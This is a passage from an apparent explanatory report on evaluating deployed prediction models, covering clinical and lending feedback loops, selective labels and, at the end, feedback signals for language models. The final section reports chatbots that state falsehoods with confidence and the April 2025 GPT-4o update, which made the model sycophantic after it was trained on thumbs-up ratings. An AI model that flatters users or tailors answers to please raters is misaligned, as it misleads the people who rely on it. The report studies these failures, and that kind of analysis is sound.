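The *intercept*, *a*, raises or lowers every risk by multiplying its odds by the same number. The *slope*, *b*, spreads the risks out or moves them closer together. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the model's high risks are too high relative to its low ones.

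| Stated risk | Stated odds | After doubling the odds (*a* = 0.69, *b* = 1) | After halving the slope (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18% | 25% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 89% | 67% |

Analysts estimate *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to recorded outcomes. The new probabilities will be too low if the records include loans that have not yet had time to default, or if experts who were preventing some of the events later leave.

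A single correction may not suit every group. In Xu's mortgage data, a model left unchanged since 2003 had a slope of 0.73 on the newest groups of loans and 1.20 on the oldest. A single correction multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so it cannot bring both to 1.

### Level and slope in mortgage data

Xu uses this formula to distinguish two problems that look alike to a lender. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers repay early to refinance, and the lender sees far more early repayments than its model predicted. Either everyone's odds of repaying early have risen by a similar factor, which calls for a new intercept, or the model's scores have become less informative. The study concerns early repayment, but a recession that raises all borrowers' odds of default would pose the same problem.

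The method takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and uses only which loans were repaid. Suppose two loans have stated odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 16, and exactly one of them is repaid early. With a slope of 1, there is an 80% chance that it was the first loan, because its odds are four times as high. If a refinancing wave triples both loans' odds, the ratio is still four and the chance is still 80%. If the slope falls to 0.5, the ratio falls to two and the chance to 67%. Because the intercept doesn't affect this calculation, Xu can run an anytime-valid test on the slope alone.

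The data cover 1.3 million US mortgages from Freddie Mac, with monthly records from 1999 to 2025. Xu monitored 20,000 loans each month under two versions of a model, one retrained every January and one left unchanged. Xu developed the analysis on data from 2004 to 2015, then ran it on data from January 2016 to August 2025.

In the later period, the monitor for the overall level gave its first alarm in January 2018 for both the unchanged model and the one retrained yearly, so retraining had not kept the overall level accurate. The main slope test gave no alarm for either model. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in the slope, indicated a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained model in August 2019. The rise is doubtful because the average slope was slightly lower after that date than before it.

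Xu's results also suggest that monthly changes in AUC are a poor sign of decline. Simulated outcomes with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUC in the earlier period and 70% in the later one, although the margins of error were wide. Most of the variation could therefore have occurred without any change in the relation between scores and outcomes. The slope, however, does not directly measure ranking, because doubling every log-odds score halves the slope but leaves the AUC unchanged.

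The method missed several targets that Xu had registered in advance. For example, the unchanged model was supposed to set off the slope alarm in the later period, but it did not. Xu also chose the main slope test after seeing the results. In simulations, an earlier version of the method took a median of 45 months to detect a severe fall in the slope, while a cumulative sum chart took 16. But the chart also gave alarms in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed, so a lender that wanted to know which of the two had changed would have to wait longer.

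Detection also takes longer with smaller portfolios. Among the runs that succeeded, the median time to show that a slope of 0.90 was below 1 was 2 months with 50,000 loans and 26 months with 2,000. These figures are for early repayments, which appear in the next month's records. Many lenders count defaults over a year, so using defaults instead would add a year to every figure.

### Updating too often

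Recalibrating every month without first testing for a decline would often adjust the model in response to chance. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts 20 events a month at a hospital. Chance alone will put the count below 16 or above 24 in nearly a third of months. After a month with 25 events, recalibration would raise the stated risks by about a quarter, though nothing about the patients had changed. Pooling a year's 240 events reduces the typical chance error from about 22% to 6%, but makes the correction slower to respond to a real change.

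Dolin and colleagues warn that continual updates can fit a model to such noise and reduce its accuracy without anyone noticing, perhaps most for small groups of patients. Continual updates also make it harder to tell which version produced a given prediction. Xu's approach is more cautious. The team adjusts the intercept if the level moves outside its tolerance, and investigates the relation between scores and outcomes if the slope does.

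Feng and colleagues are more favourable to frequent updating. In their simulations, retraining often restored calibration after a small shift before the chart could detect it. When they retrained the nausea model after every ten patients, its AUC recovered from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and the chart found no further change in calibration. But they had to keep the patients used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring, because a model looks better than it is when tested on outcomes it was trained on. The first chart had dated the shift to May 2020. With only 60% of the records left for monitoring, it took until October to collect the 200 patients needed to start the new chart.

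## What goes wrong when people act on the predictions being tested?

Cumulative sum charts and the other tests for decline compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. But a hospital uses a sepsis model so that doctors will treat the patients it flags, and good treatment changes those outcomes. A bank uses a model that predicts loan defaults to decide who gets a loan, so it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

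When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes used to test it. A useful model can look inaccurate because people prevented the events it predicted. If they instead withhold help from patients with poor predicted outcomes, a harmful model can look accurate.

### Masked outcomes

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 100 of them. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would have the event the model predicts, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 100, which prevents 30 of the 60 events.

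| Group | Patients | Events without treatment | Events recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| No alert | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 50 |

The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts followed by the event, falls from 60% to 30%. Sensitivity falls from 75% (60 of 80 events) to 60% (30 of 50). Yet the model gave the same patients the same scores. An evaluator who sees only the last column will count 70 false alarms, including the 30 patients whom the alert helped.

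A more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate. If the treatment averted 54 events instead of 30, the recorded positive predictive value would be 6% and the sensitivity 23%. If doctors instead stopped responding to the alerts, the positive predictive value would return to 60%, but 30 more patients would have the event.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how acting on a prediction might distort a model's evaluation on a ward. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and someone who later evaluates the model concludes that it overstates risk.

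Ansari and colleagues estimated how large the effect could be by taking a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, keeping its real predictions, and simulating extra treatment. They relabeled some patients who had an alert but no treatment as treated, and removed some of the events among them. The model's AUC was 0.86 on the original records and fell as low as 0.24 as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores were less likely to have the event than patients with low scores, which makes sense if doctors rescue nearly everyone the model flags. A hospital that read the low AUC as a sign of poor predictions might scrap the model.

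### Correcting the figures

Ansari and colleagues also derived formulas that undo the distortion. Write *D* for the event, *A* for an alert and *N* for no alert. *CE* is the model's causal effect on the overall event rate, meaning the recorded rate minus the rate there would have been without the model. In the example it is 5% − 8%, or −0.03. Then

positive predictive value = *P*(*D*|*A*) − *CE*/*P*(*A*) = 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60,

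sensitivity = 1 − *P*(*D* and *N*)/(*P*(*D*) − *CE*) = 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75.

The first formula adds the 30 averted events back to the events counted among the 100 patients with alerts. The second also adds them back to the total number of events, which includes the 20 the model missed. A similar correction raises specificity, the share of patients without the event who had no alert, from a recorded 93% to 96%.

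The *negative predictive value* is the share of patients without an alert who don't have the event, here 880 of 900, or 97.8%. It needs no correction if the model affects doctors only through its alerts, because these 900 patients then get the same care, and have the same outcomes, as they would without the model. But doctors may come to assume that a patient without an alert is safe. If they monitored these patients less closely and 10 more had the event, the negative predictive value would drop to 96.7% even though the model hadn't changed.

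The difficulty is *CE*, because nobody observes the 8%. An analyst could take it from the years before the model arrived, but only by assuming that patients, treatments and doctors' habits have stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues build it up from the treatment instead:

*CE* = (effect of treatment on those treated after release × share treated after) − (effect on those treated before × share treated before).

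In the example, no patients received the treatment before release. Afterwards, a tenth of patients received it, and their risk fell by an average of 30 percentage points, which gives −0.30 × 0.10 = −0.03. An analyst who wrongly estimated the effect at 40 percentage points would calculate a positive predictive value of 70%.

This kind of error matters more when the model leads to many extra treatments per alert. Ansari and colleagues therefore expect it to matter little where capacity is fixed, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, because the model can't increase the number of transfers. That seems too hopeful, since a full unit can take a flagged patient only by turning someone else away. If that person had no alert, the model has changed the care of patients without alerts.

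The work is a preprint, and the correction was tested in a simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians, some more inclined than others to follow alerts. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The method covers yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so a hospital couldn't apply it directly to a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

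### Self-fulfilling predictions

Doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook, rather than giving it to those at highest risk. In small-cell lung cancer, for instance, they use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can be both *harmful*, meaning that a group of patients does worse than before deployment, and *self-fulfilling*, meaning that its AUC stays level or rises after deployment. The proof uses a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold,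 and the mix of patients stays the same.

Their illustration is a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital has taken it from the patients it helped and left it with those it didn't. With invented numbers:

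| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups are now further apart and easier to rank. Good results before release don't rule this out, since the proof doesn't depend on how well the model ranked past patients. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average and had no extreme effects.

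Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on what the model predicts and what doctors did before:

| The model predicts | Before the model, doctors treated | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
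| A bad outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row of the table and the 1,000-patient example in the last. In that example, the AUC of the alerts falls from 0.85 to 0.76 because the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table only for judging a model after a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation. The table also assumes that doctors treated either all patients or none before the model was deployed, whereas in most hospitals they treated some.

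Calibration gives a better hint that something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after release only if it changed no treatment decision that made a difference. A model meant to improve treatment should therefore lose its calibration. But the loss looks the same whether patients were helped or harmed. The radiotherapy model predicted a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 30% survived. Suppose the alert model predicted a 60% risk for flagged patients, and 30% had the event. Both predictions were too high, but per 100 patients, the first group lost 20 lives and the second avoided 30 events. An evaluator can tell the harm from the benefit only by knowing what each outcome means. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore criticise American and European medical regulators for centring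 their monitoring guidance on predictive performance.

Retraining can then make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps to decide who receives ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Based on past records, the model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, so these patients don't receive it and die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but nobody finds out whether it would now help these patients, because none of them receive it. Like the radiotherapy case, this one is hypothetical, and neither paper estimates how often this happens.

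### Performative prediction

Masked outcomes and self-fulfilling predictions are special cases of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory. Its opening example is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it considers them risky, which makes them more likely to default.

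An ordinary theory of learning assumes one fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying that model, and its *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(*Z*; θ), with cases *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

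Organisations rarely know *D*(θ) in advance, so they retrain on data collected while the last model was in use, deploy the result and later retrain again. If retraining eventually stops changing the model, the model is *performatively stable*. Its predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can also be read as a stylised loan book. Two equally large groups of applicants would default at rates of 60% and 40% if charged a neutral interest rate. The bank charges more interest when the predicted risk is above 50%, and each point above 50% adds 0.2 points to the true risk. Predictions below 50% have the opposite effect. A model trained on old data predicts 60% for the riskier group, and the higher interest pushes its default rate to 62%. Retraining then raises the prediction to 62%, which pushes the default rate to 62.4%, and with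 further retraining both settle at 62.5%.

That model is stable, but it doesn't have the lowest performative risk. With squared error as the loss, the model with the lowest risk predicts a 66.7% default rate for the riskier group, of whom 63.3% then default. Although this model is miscalibrated, its error is smaller than the stable model's because the extra interest makes default in that group slightly more predictable. Neither criterion measures whether borrowers are better off. The ECMO model is also stable, because once it predicts a 0% chance of survival for transplant patients, none of them receive the treatment and all of them die.

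Sometimes retraining never produces a stable model. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose the hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The model predicts a 60% risk for flagged patients, doctors treat them, and 30% have the event. After retraining on these records, the model predicts 30%, so doctors stop treating and 60% have the event. The next version predicts 60% again. Each version is accurate for the data it was trained on, but every second version leaves these patients untreated.

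Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining does converge under certain conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that a plot of the error is a rounded bowl with a single lowest point. The world must also respond gently to the model:

distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′,

with ε small enough. The loan book meets this condition, since small changes in stated risk have small effects on default. A treatment threshold doesn't, because moving the stated risk from 51% to 49% switches off treatment for a whole group at once.

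When the conditions hold and the loss doesn't change too abruptly, any stable model is also close to the one with the lowest performative risk, but otherwise it may be far from it. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding a stable model converge on the one with the highest performative risk. A later review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), lists refinements such as a penalty that keeps each version of the model close to the previous one. In the alert example, smaller steps would end the large swings but leave the stated risk hovering around 50%, which is neither the risk with treatment nor the risk without it.

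### Selective labels

The hospital in the ECMO example loses any chance of learning how transplant patients fare on the machine. Banks and courts have this problem from the beginning. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a way to evaluate models under these conditions and tested it in several areas, including criminal justice. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others. The court later learns which released defendants failed to appear, but it can't observe whether the detained defendants would have. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data come from the same decision system that the evaluation is meant to improve.

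The missing outcomes can mislead a model because judges also see things that never reach the file, so the defendants they release may differ from those they jail even when their records match. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 50 of them have relatives in court who promise to bring them back. The judge releases those 50, and 5 fail to appear. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have failed to appear. A model trained on the released defendants gives all 100 a risk of 10%, although 25% would have failed to appear if all had been released. Testing the model on more records doesn't reveal the error, because those records also have outcomes only for released defendants.

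This problem is harder to notice in sepsis labels, because Sepsis-3 counts patients who were neither tested nor treated as free of sepsis. The evaluator sees a negative outcome for these patients and can't tell that the outcome is missing.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the difficulty by using differences between judges, a method they call *contraction*. It works where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to appear. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's score and removes the 20 with the highest risk. If 10 of those 20 failed to appear, 8 of the remaining 70 did too. The evaluator can then compare 8 failures under the model with 12 under the strict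 judge at the same release rate, using only observed outcomes.

The comparison works only up to the release rate of the most lenient judge. If no judge releases more than 90% of defendants, the records can't show how the model would do at 95%, and if the most lenient judge has handled few cases, the estimates will be rough. The comparison also doesn't work for a bank where every branch applies the same cut-off. The more common statistical correction gives extra weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the unlabelled ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here, even when the model has all the information the experts had. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to weight.

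### Comparing the remedies

Tracking patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy avoids the masking, but it doesn't measure how good the model itself is. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians distrust a good model or have no effective treatment, and may improve because of the season. To judge the model itself, an organisation has to find out or estimate what would have happened without it. The main ways of doing so differ in what they assume and in who bears the burden.

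| Remedy | Main assumption | Main cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Staff treat held-out patients as they would if there were no model | Some alerts go unused for as long as monitoring lasts | Some patients miss a warning that might have helped |
| Both arms of a randomised trial | Analysts can estimate each patient's untreated risk and the effect of treatment | Organising the trial | The control group goes without the treatment |
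| Causal adjustment of ordinary records | The records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome | Specialist analysis | No patient loses care, but a wrong correction may keep a bad model in use |
| Comparison around the alert threshold | Patients just above and just below it differ only in the alert | Many patients with scores near the threshold | Little, since care follows the usual rule |

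Holdouts, which withhold a random share of alerts, require the least demanding assumption. In the 1,000-patient example, estimating the positive predictive value to within ten percentage points would take about 92 withheld alerts. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, it would need about 9,200 patients to reach that number. But about 28 of the 92 patients whose alerts were withheld would suffer an event that treatment would have averted. Withholding alerts is hard to defend once clinicians rely on the model and its use is the standard of care.

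Choosing at random whom to act on is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help, or when staff can't respond to all of them anyway. At Duke, staff could act on only about a quarter of the discharges that a readmission model flagged. A lottery among the flagged patients would not have reduced the total amount of care, but it would have kept staff from putting the neediest first. A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject and accept the defaults as the cost of information, but a court could hardly release defendants at random.

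A holdout fails when the model has already changed how people work. After months of alerts, doctors may have learnt which patients the model tends to flag and treat them even when the alert is withheld, preventing some of the events the holdout was meant to reveal. Or they may take the missing alert as reassurance and do less than they would have done before the model existed, so that some events happen that they would once have prevented.

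### Using both arms of a trial

A hospital running a randomised trial of a treatment can test a model on the control group, whose outcomes the treatment hasn't affected. This wastes the data from the treated group, which is often half the patients or more. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives a way to use both groups.

They estimate in two ways what the treated patients' outcomes would have been without treatment. One way is to learn from the control group how risky each kind of patient is. A treated patient with an estimated untreated risk of 30% then counts as three tenths of an event and seven tenths of a non-event. The other way starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and adds back the events that the treatment probably prevented. Chen and colleagues average the AUCs from these two calculations and combine the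 result with the control group's:

AUC = (1 − π) × AUC(control) + π × AUC(treated, reweighted),

where π is the share of patients who received the treatment.

They applied this method to a trial at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in which some of the 1,518 discharged patients received a phone call to check on them. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model predicted unplanned returns within 30 days better than the LACE index, the score it already used. Evaluators who used only the control group needed a trial of more than 1,000 patients for an 80% chance of showing an improvement. Reweighting both groups reduced that to about 200.

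That reduction alone doesn't show that the method gives the right answer, because simply averaging the two groups' AUCs, which Chen and colleagues prove is biased, also reduced the number, to about 500. Their second dataset, which is more persuasive, contains 15,806 urine infections that laboratories had tested for resistance to several antibiotics, so the outcome under either of two drugs was known for every patient. They simulated a trial from these records and ranked 31 models. With samples of up to 1,000, their method ranked the models more accurately than using the control group alone did, while simple averaging made the ranking worse. In artificial data, however, simple averaging often improved the ranking. It misranks models when one gives higher scores than another to the patients whom treatment affects most, and an evaluator can't easily know this beforehand.

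The method depends on good estimates of untreated risk and treatment effect, which are hard to get from a small trial. A trial's results also apply to the model only for the period in which the trial ran. The Michigan review board classed the study as quality improvement and waived consent because the hospital was randomising phone calls it already made. A board would be unlikely to do the same for a trial that randomised antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Pausing the calls for everyone would also have produced outcomes unaffected by them, but the hospital would have had to furlough or reassign the staff who make them.

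Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a different kind of trial, in which caregivers are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, and evaluators compare how their patients fare. This measures system performance and would have exposed the problem with the radiotherapy model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree in principle but point out that planning, running and publishing such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

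### Adjusting ordinary records

Causal adjustment needs no experiment. The analyst estimates the effect of treatment from records of ordinary care and puts it into formulas like those of Ansari and colleagues. But doctors treat the sickest patients, who may do worse than untreated patients even if the treatment works. The analyst can adjust for every recorded difference between the two groups but can't prove that no unrecorded difference mattered. Still, the effect of a treatment often stays the same for years, so one careful estimate may serve many evaluations.

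Adding treatment to the model as an input is not a substitute, because the model may associate treatment with higher risk, since sicker patients receive it. It may then predict a higher risk for treated patients just when their risk has fallen. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, say that heart disease models commonly get the effect of blood pressure drugs backwards in this way.

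Feng and colleagues monitor only untreated patients, which avoids the need to estimate treatment effects. They show that this can reveal changes in calibration under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded factors, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would have the event without treatment, but doctors treat the sickest, so the rate among the untreated is 30%. As long as the ten-point gap stays the same, a rise from 30% to 40% among the untreated still means that the risk at that score has risen.

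The approach doesn't work for AUC or sensitivity, because these depend on the mix of patients and most untreated patients have low scores. It also becomes less reliable as doctors come to trust the model. If they treat 98 of every 100 patients with an alert, only two are left for checking whether the high scores are still right. Reweighting those two to represent all 100 would make each count as 50 patients, so one unusual case could swing the result. Feng and colleagues mention TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose users' earlier experience with it affected how likely they were to respond to an alert. When trust changes like this, the bias may well change too.

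### Comparing patients around the threshold

A fixed alert threshold creates something close to an experiment. If the threshold is 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are nearly the same, but only those who score 61 get an alert. If 20% of the patients at 59 die and 12% of those at 61 do, the alert probably lowered the death rate by about eight percentage points. Nobody loses care that they would have received under the usual rule. This is called a *regression discontinuity* design. Its central assumption, continuity, is that without the alert the death rate would change smoothly across the threshold.

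This comparison estimates the alert's effect on patients near the threshold. An analyst could use it to estimate how many events the alerts masked, but only by assuming that treatment helps a patient who scores 95 as much as one who scores 61. The comparison fails if doctors can see the scores and start treating at 55, or if the same threshold triggers something else, such as a transfer to another ward. It is also less clear when the model updates scores every few minutes, since a patient at 59 may reach 61 within the hour.

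It also fails when the hospital keeps changing the model or the threshold in response to earlier patients, because one patient's outcome then affects whether the next gets an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalculating the score each patient would have had under the other versions of the model and threshold, and comparing patients who are alike on all of them. This requires the hospital to have kept every version and the original inputs.

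One simulation tested the method on a heart disease programme that could take 30% of patients. The simulated clinic first referred everyone with a ten-year risk above 10%, then adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients until it settled at about 18%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true effect was 24.7. In a second simulation, of a cholesterol drug, the estimated reduction was 2.0 mg/dL (interval 1.0 to 3.1), and the true reduction was 1.7. Both intervals contained the true effect, but the second is wide for a simulation in which the assumptions hold by design.

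### Models that state the risk under each treatment

Developers can also change what the model predicts. An ordinary model predicts risk under the care past patients received. *Prediction under intervention* gives a separate risk for each option, such as the chance of a heart attack with statins and without them. An evaluator can then compare treated patients' outcomes with the risk predicted under treatment, so a heart attack prevented by statins no longer counts against the model. The treated patients must still be comparable with the people the prediction was meant for.

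Sperrin and colleagues developed models of this kind for heart disease and stroke and applied them to the records of 4 million people in the UK. A simple version of the model includes a drug's effect as measured in earlier trials. This works at the first visit but not at the second. If a patient's blood pressure has fallen from 140 to 130 on the drug, the model lowers its risk estimate once because the patient takes the drug and again because the pressure is lower. But the drug reduces risk largely by lowering blood pressure, so the model counts much of the benefit twice. They solve this by continuing to use the blood pressure reading from before treatment.

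The developer has to know which risk factors each treatment acts on, and mistakes about this affect every prediction. The method also can't supply outcomes that no one has recorded. If a hospital has never given ECMO to a transplant patient, a model can't learn from the hospital's records how such a patient would do.

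## What do makers of language models and agents learn from use?

A hospital that uses a sepsis model knows which outcome to look for, and the patient is usually still in the hospital when it happens. The developer of a general-purpose language model has neither advantage. People use the same chatbot to plan a holiday, check a contract and ask about a rash, and no single outcome can be used to evaluate all three.

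Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, reads the answer and closes the window. The outcome is whether she gets the money back, which may take months to settle, and nothing connects that result to the conversation. The developer has only her question, the answer and perhaps a "thanks" she typed before trying the advice.

*Agents* are language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. They leave more evidence, because their developer can often see whether a program ran or a booking went through. But a program can run and still do the wrong thing, and the person who discovers this may be a customer who never tells the developer.

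### The signals in use

Developers make do with proxies, most of which they can collect automatically.

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user's opinion on reading the answer | Users who don't rate, and errors the user can't recognise |
| Edits | Changes the user makes to a draft inside the product | Changes made after copying the draft elsewhere |
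| Retries | A user asking again or requesting a new answer | Users who gave up after the first answer |
| Accepted code | A programmer keeping a suggestion | Later deletions, and faults that appear in use |
| Comparison of randomly assigned versions | The difference between versions on any of the signals above | Whatever the chosen signal misses, and slow effects |
| Automated summaries of conversations | Topics and apparent failures across many conversations | What the user did next, and errors that the summarising model also fails to notice |
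| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed and traced to the system | Unnoticed harm, and how often the system works well |

The same action can also mean different things. Someone who asks for a birthday poem three times may be enjoying the variety, while someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula three times probably got one that doesn't work. A lawyer who pastes a draft into a word processor and rewrites half of it there leaves the same log as one who sends the draft unchanged.

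Unlike the other signals, an *A/B test* can separate the effect of an update from the effect of changes in who uses the product. Developers assign users to versions at random, so the two groups are alike on average and a difference in ratings comes from the versions. Developers still have to judge whether higher ratings mean the product is better.

### Failures that draw no complaint

Ratings and retries depend on the user noticing that something went wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how often users give no sign of a failure. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, whose users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously. They took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and any that were adversarial,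 explicit or impossible to classify, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

Language models analyzed the conversations in two stages. First, they tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as the user expressing frustration or the chatbot contradicting itself. Then a model, given only a short report of the tags, judged whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

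This method flagged 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user reacted to some failures and missed others. Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures that users missed into eight types, and one conversation could have several.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and doesn't say so |
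| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting the chatbot and keeps getting much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier claim without acknowledging it |
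| Partial recovery | The chatbot corrects a failure, but only in part |
| Mystery failure | None of the other types explains what went wrong |

The first three were the most common. Only 10 conversations fell into the last.

The 79% figure overstates how often users who could have objected didn't, because in 63% of the sampled conversations the user wrote only one message and had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, users didn't react to 50% of failures. This is a better guide, though it still includes failures in the final answer, which no later message could address. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore miss about half the failures in these longer conversations.

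It is also uncertain how many of the 62,557 were really failures. Potts and Sudhof compared two models as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models agreed on 94% of verdicts with the two-stage method and 86% when they read the conversations directly. But in the two-stage method both judges read the same report, so they would tend to agree even if the tags in it were wrong. Agreement on the tags was weaker. On whether an answer contained a factual error, it was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Potts and Sudhof read samples themselves to develop the categories, but they don't report how well the final verdicts matched human ones.

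Because the WildChat models are old, Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is informative, although one of the four models was also the judge. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this result is much less informative because no user was there to react to the new answers.

Complaints are also spread unevenly across kinds of work. Software development was most strongly associated with visible failures, probably because programmers can run the code and see it break. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing. A developer who fixes whatever users complain about will therefore tend to improve the model's coding sooner than its creative writing.

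### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what happened.

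The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

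Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on stored prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk internally but had no test for it in the release process.

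The numbers were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about the update. The company released it because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences correctly. Suppose 1,000 users of each version describe a plan with a serious flaw, and 70% of those who hear about the flaw give a thumbs up, compared with 90% of those who hear only encouragement.

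| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users told about the flaw | 600 | 200 |
| Users only encouraged | 400 | 800 |
| Thumbs up | 780 | 860 |

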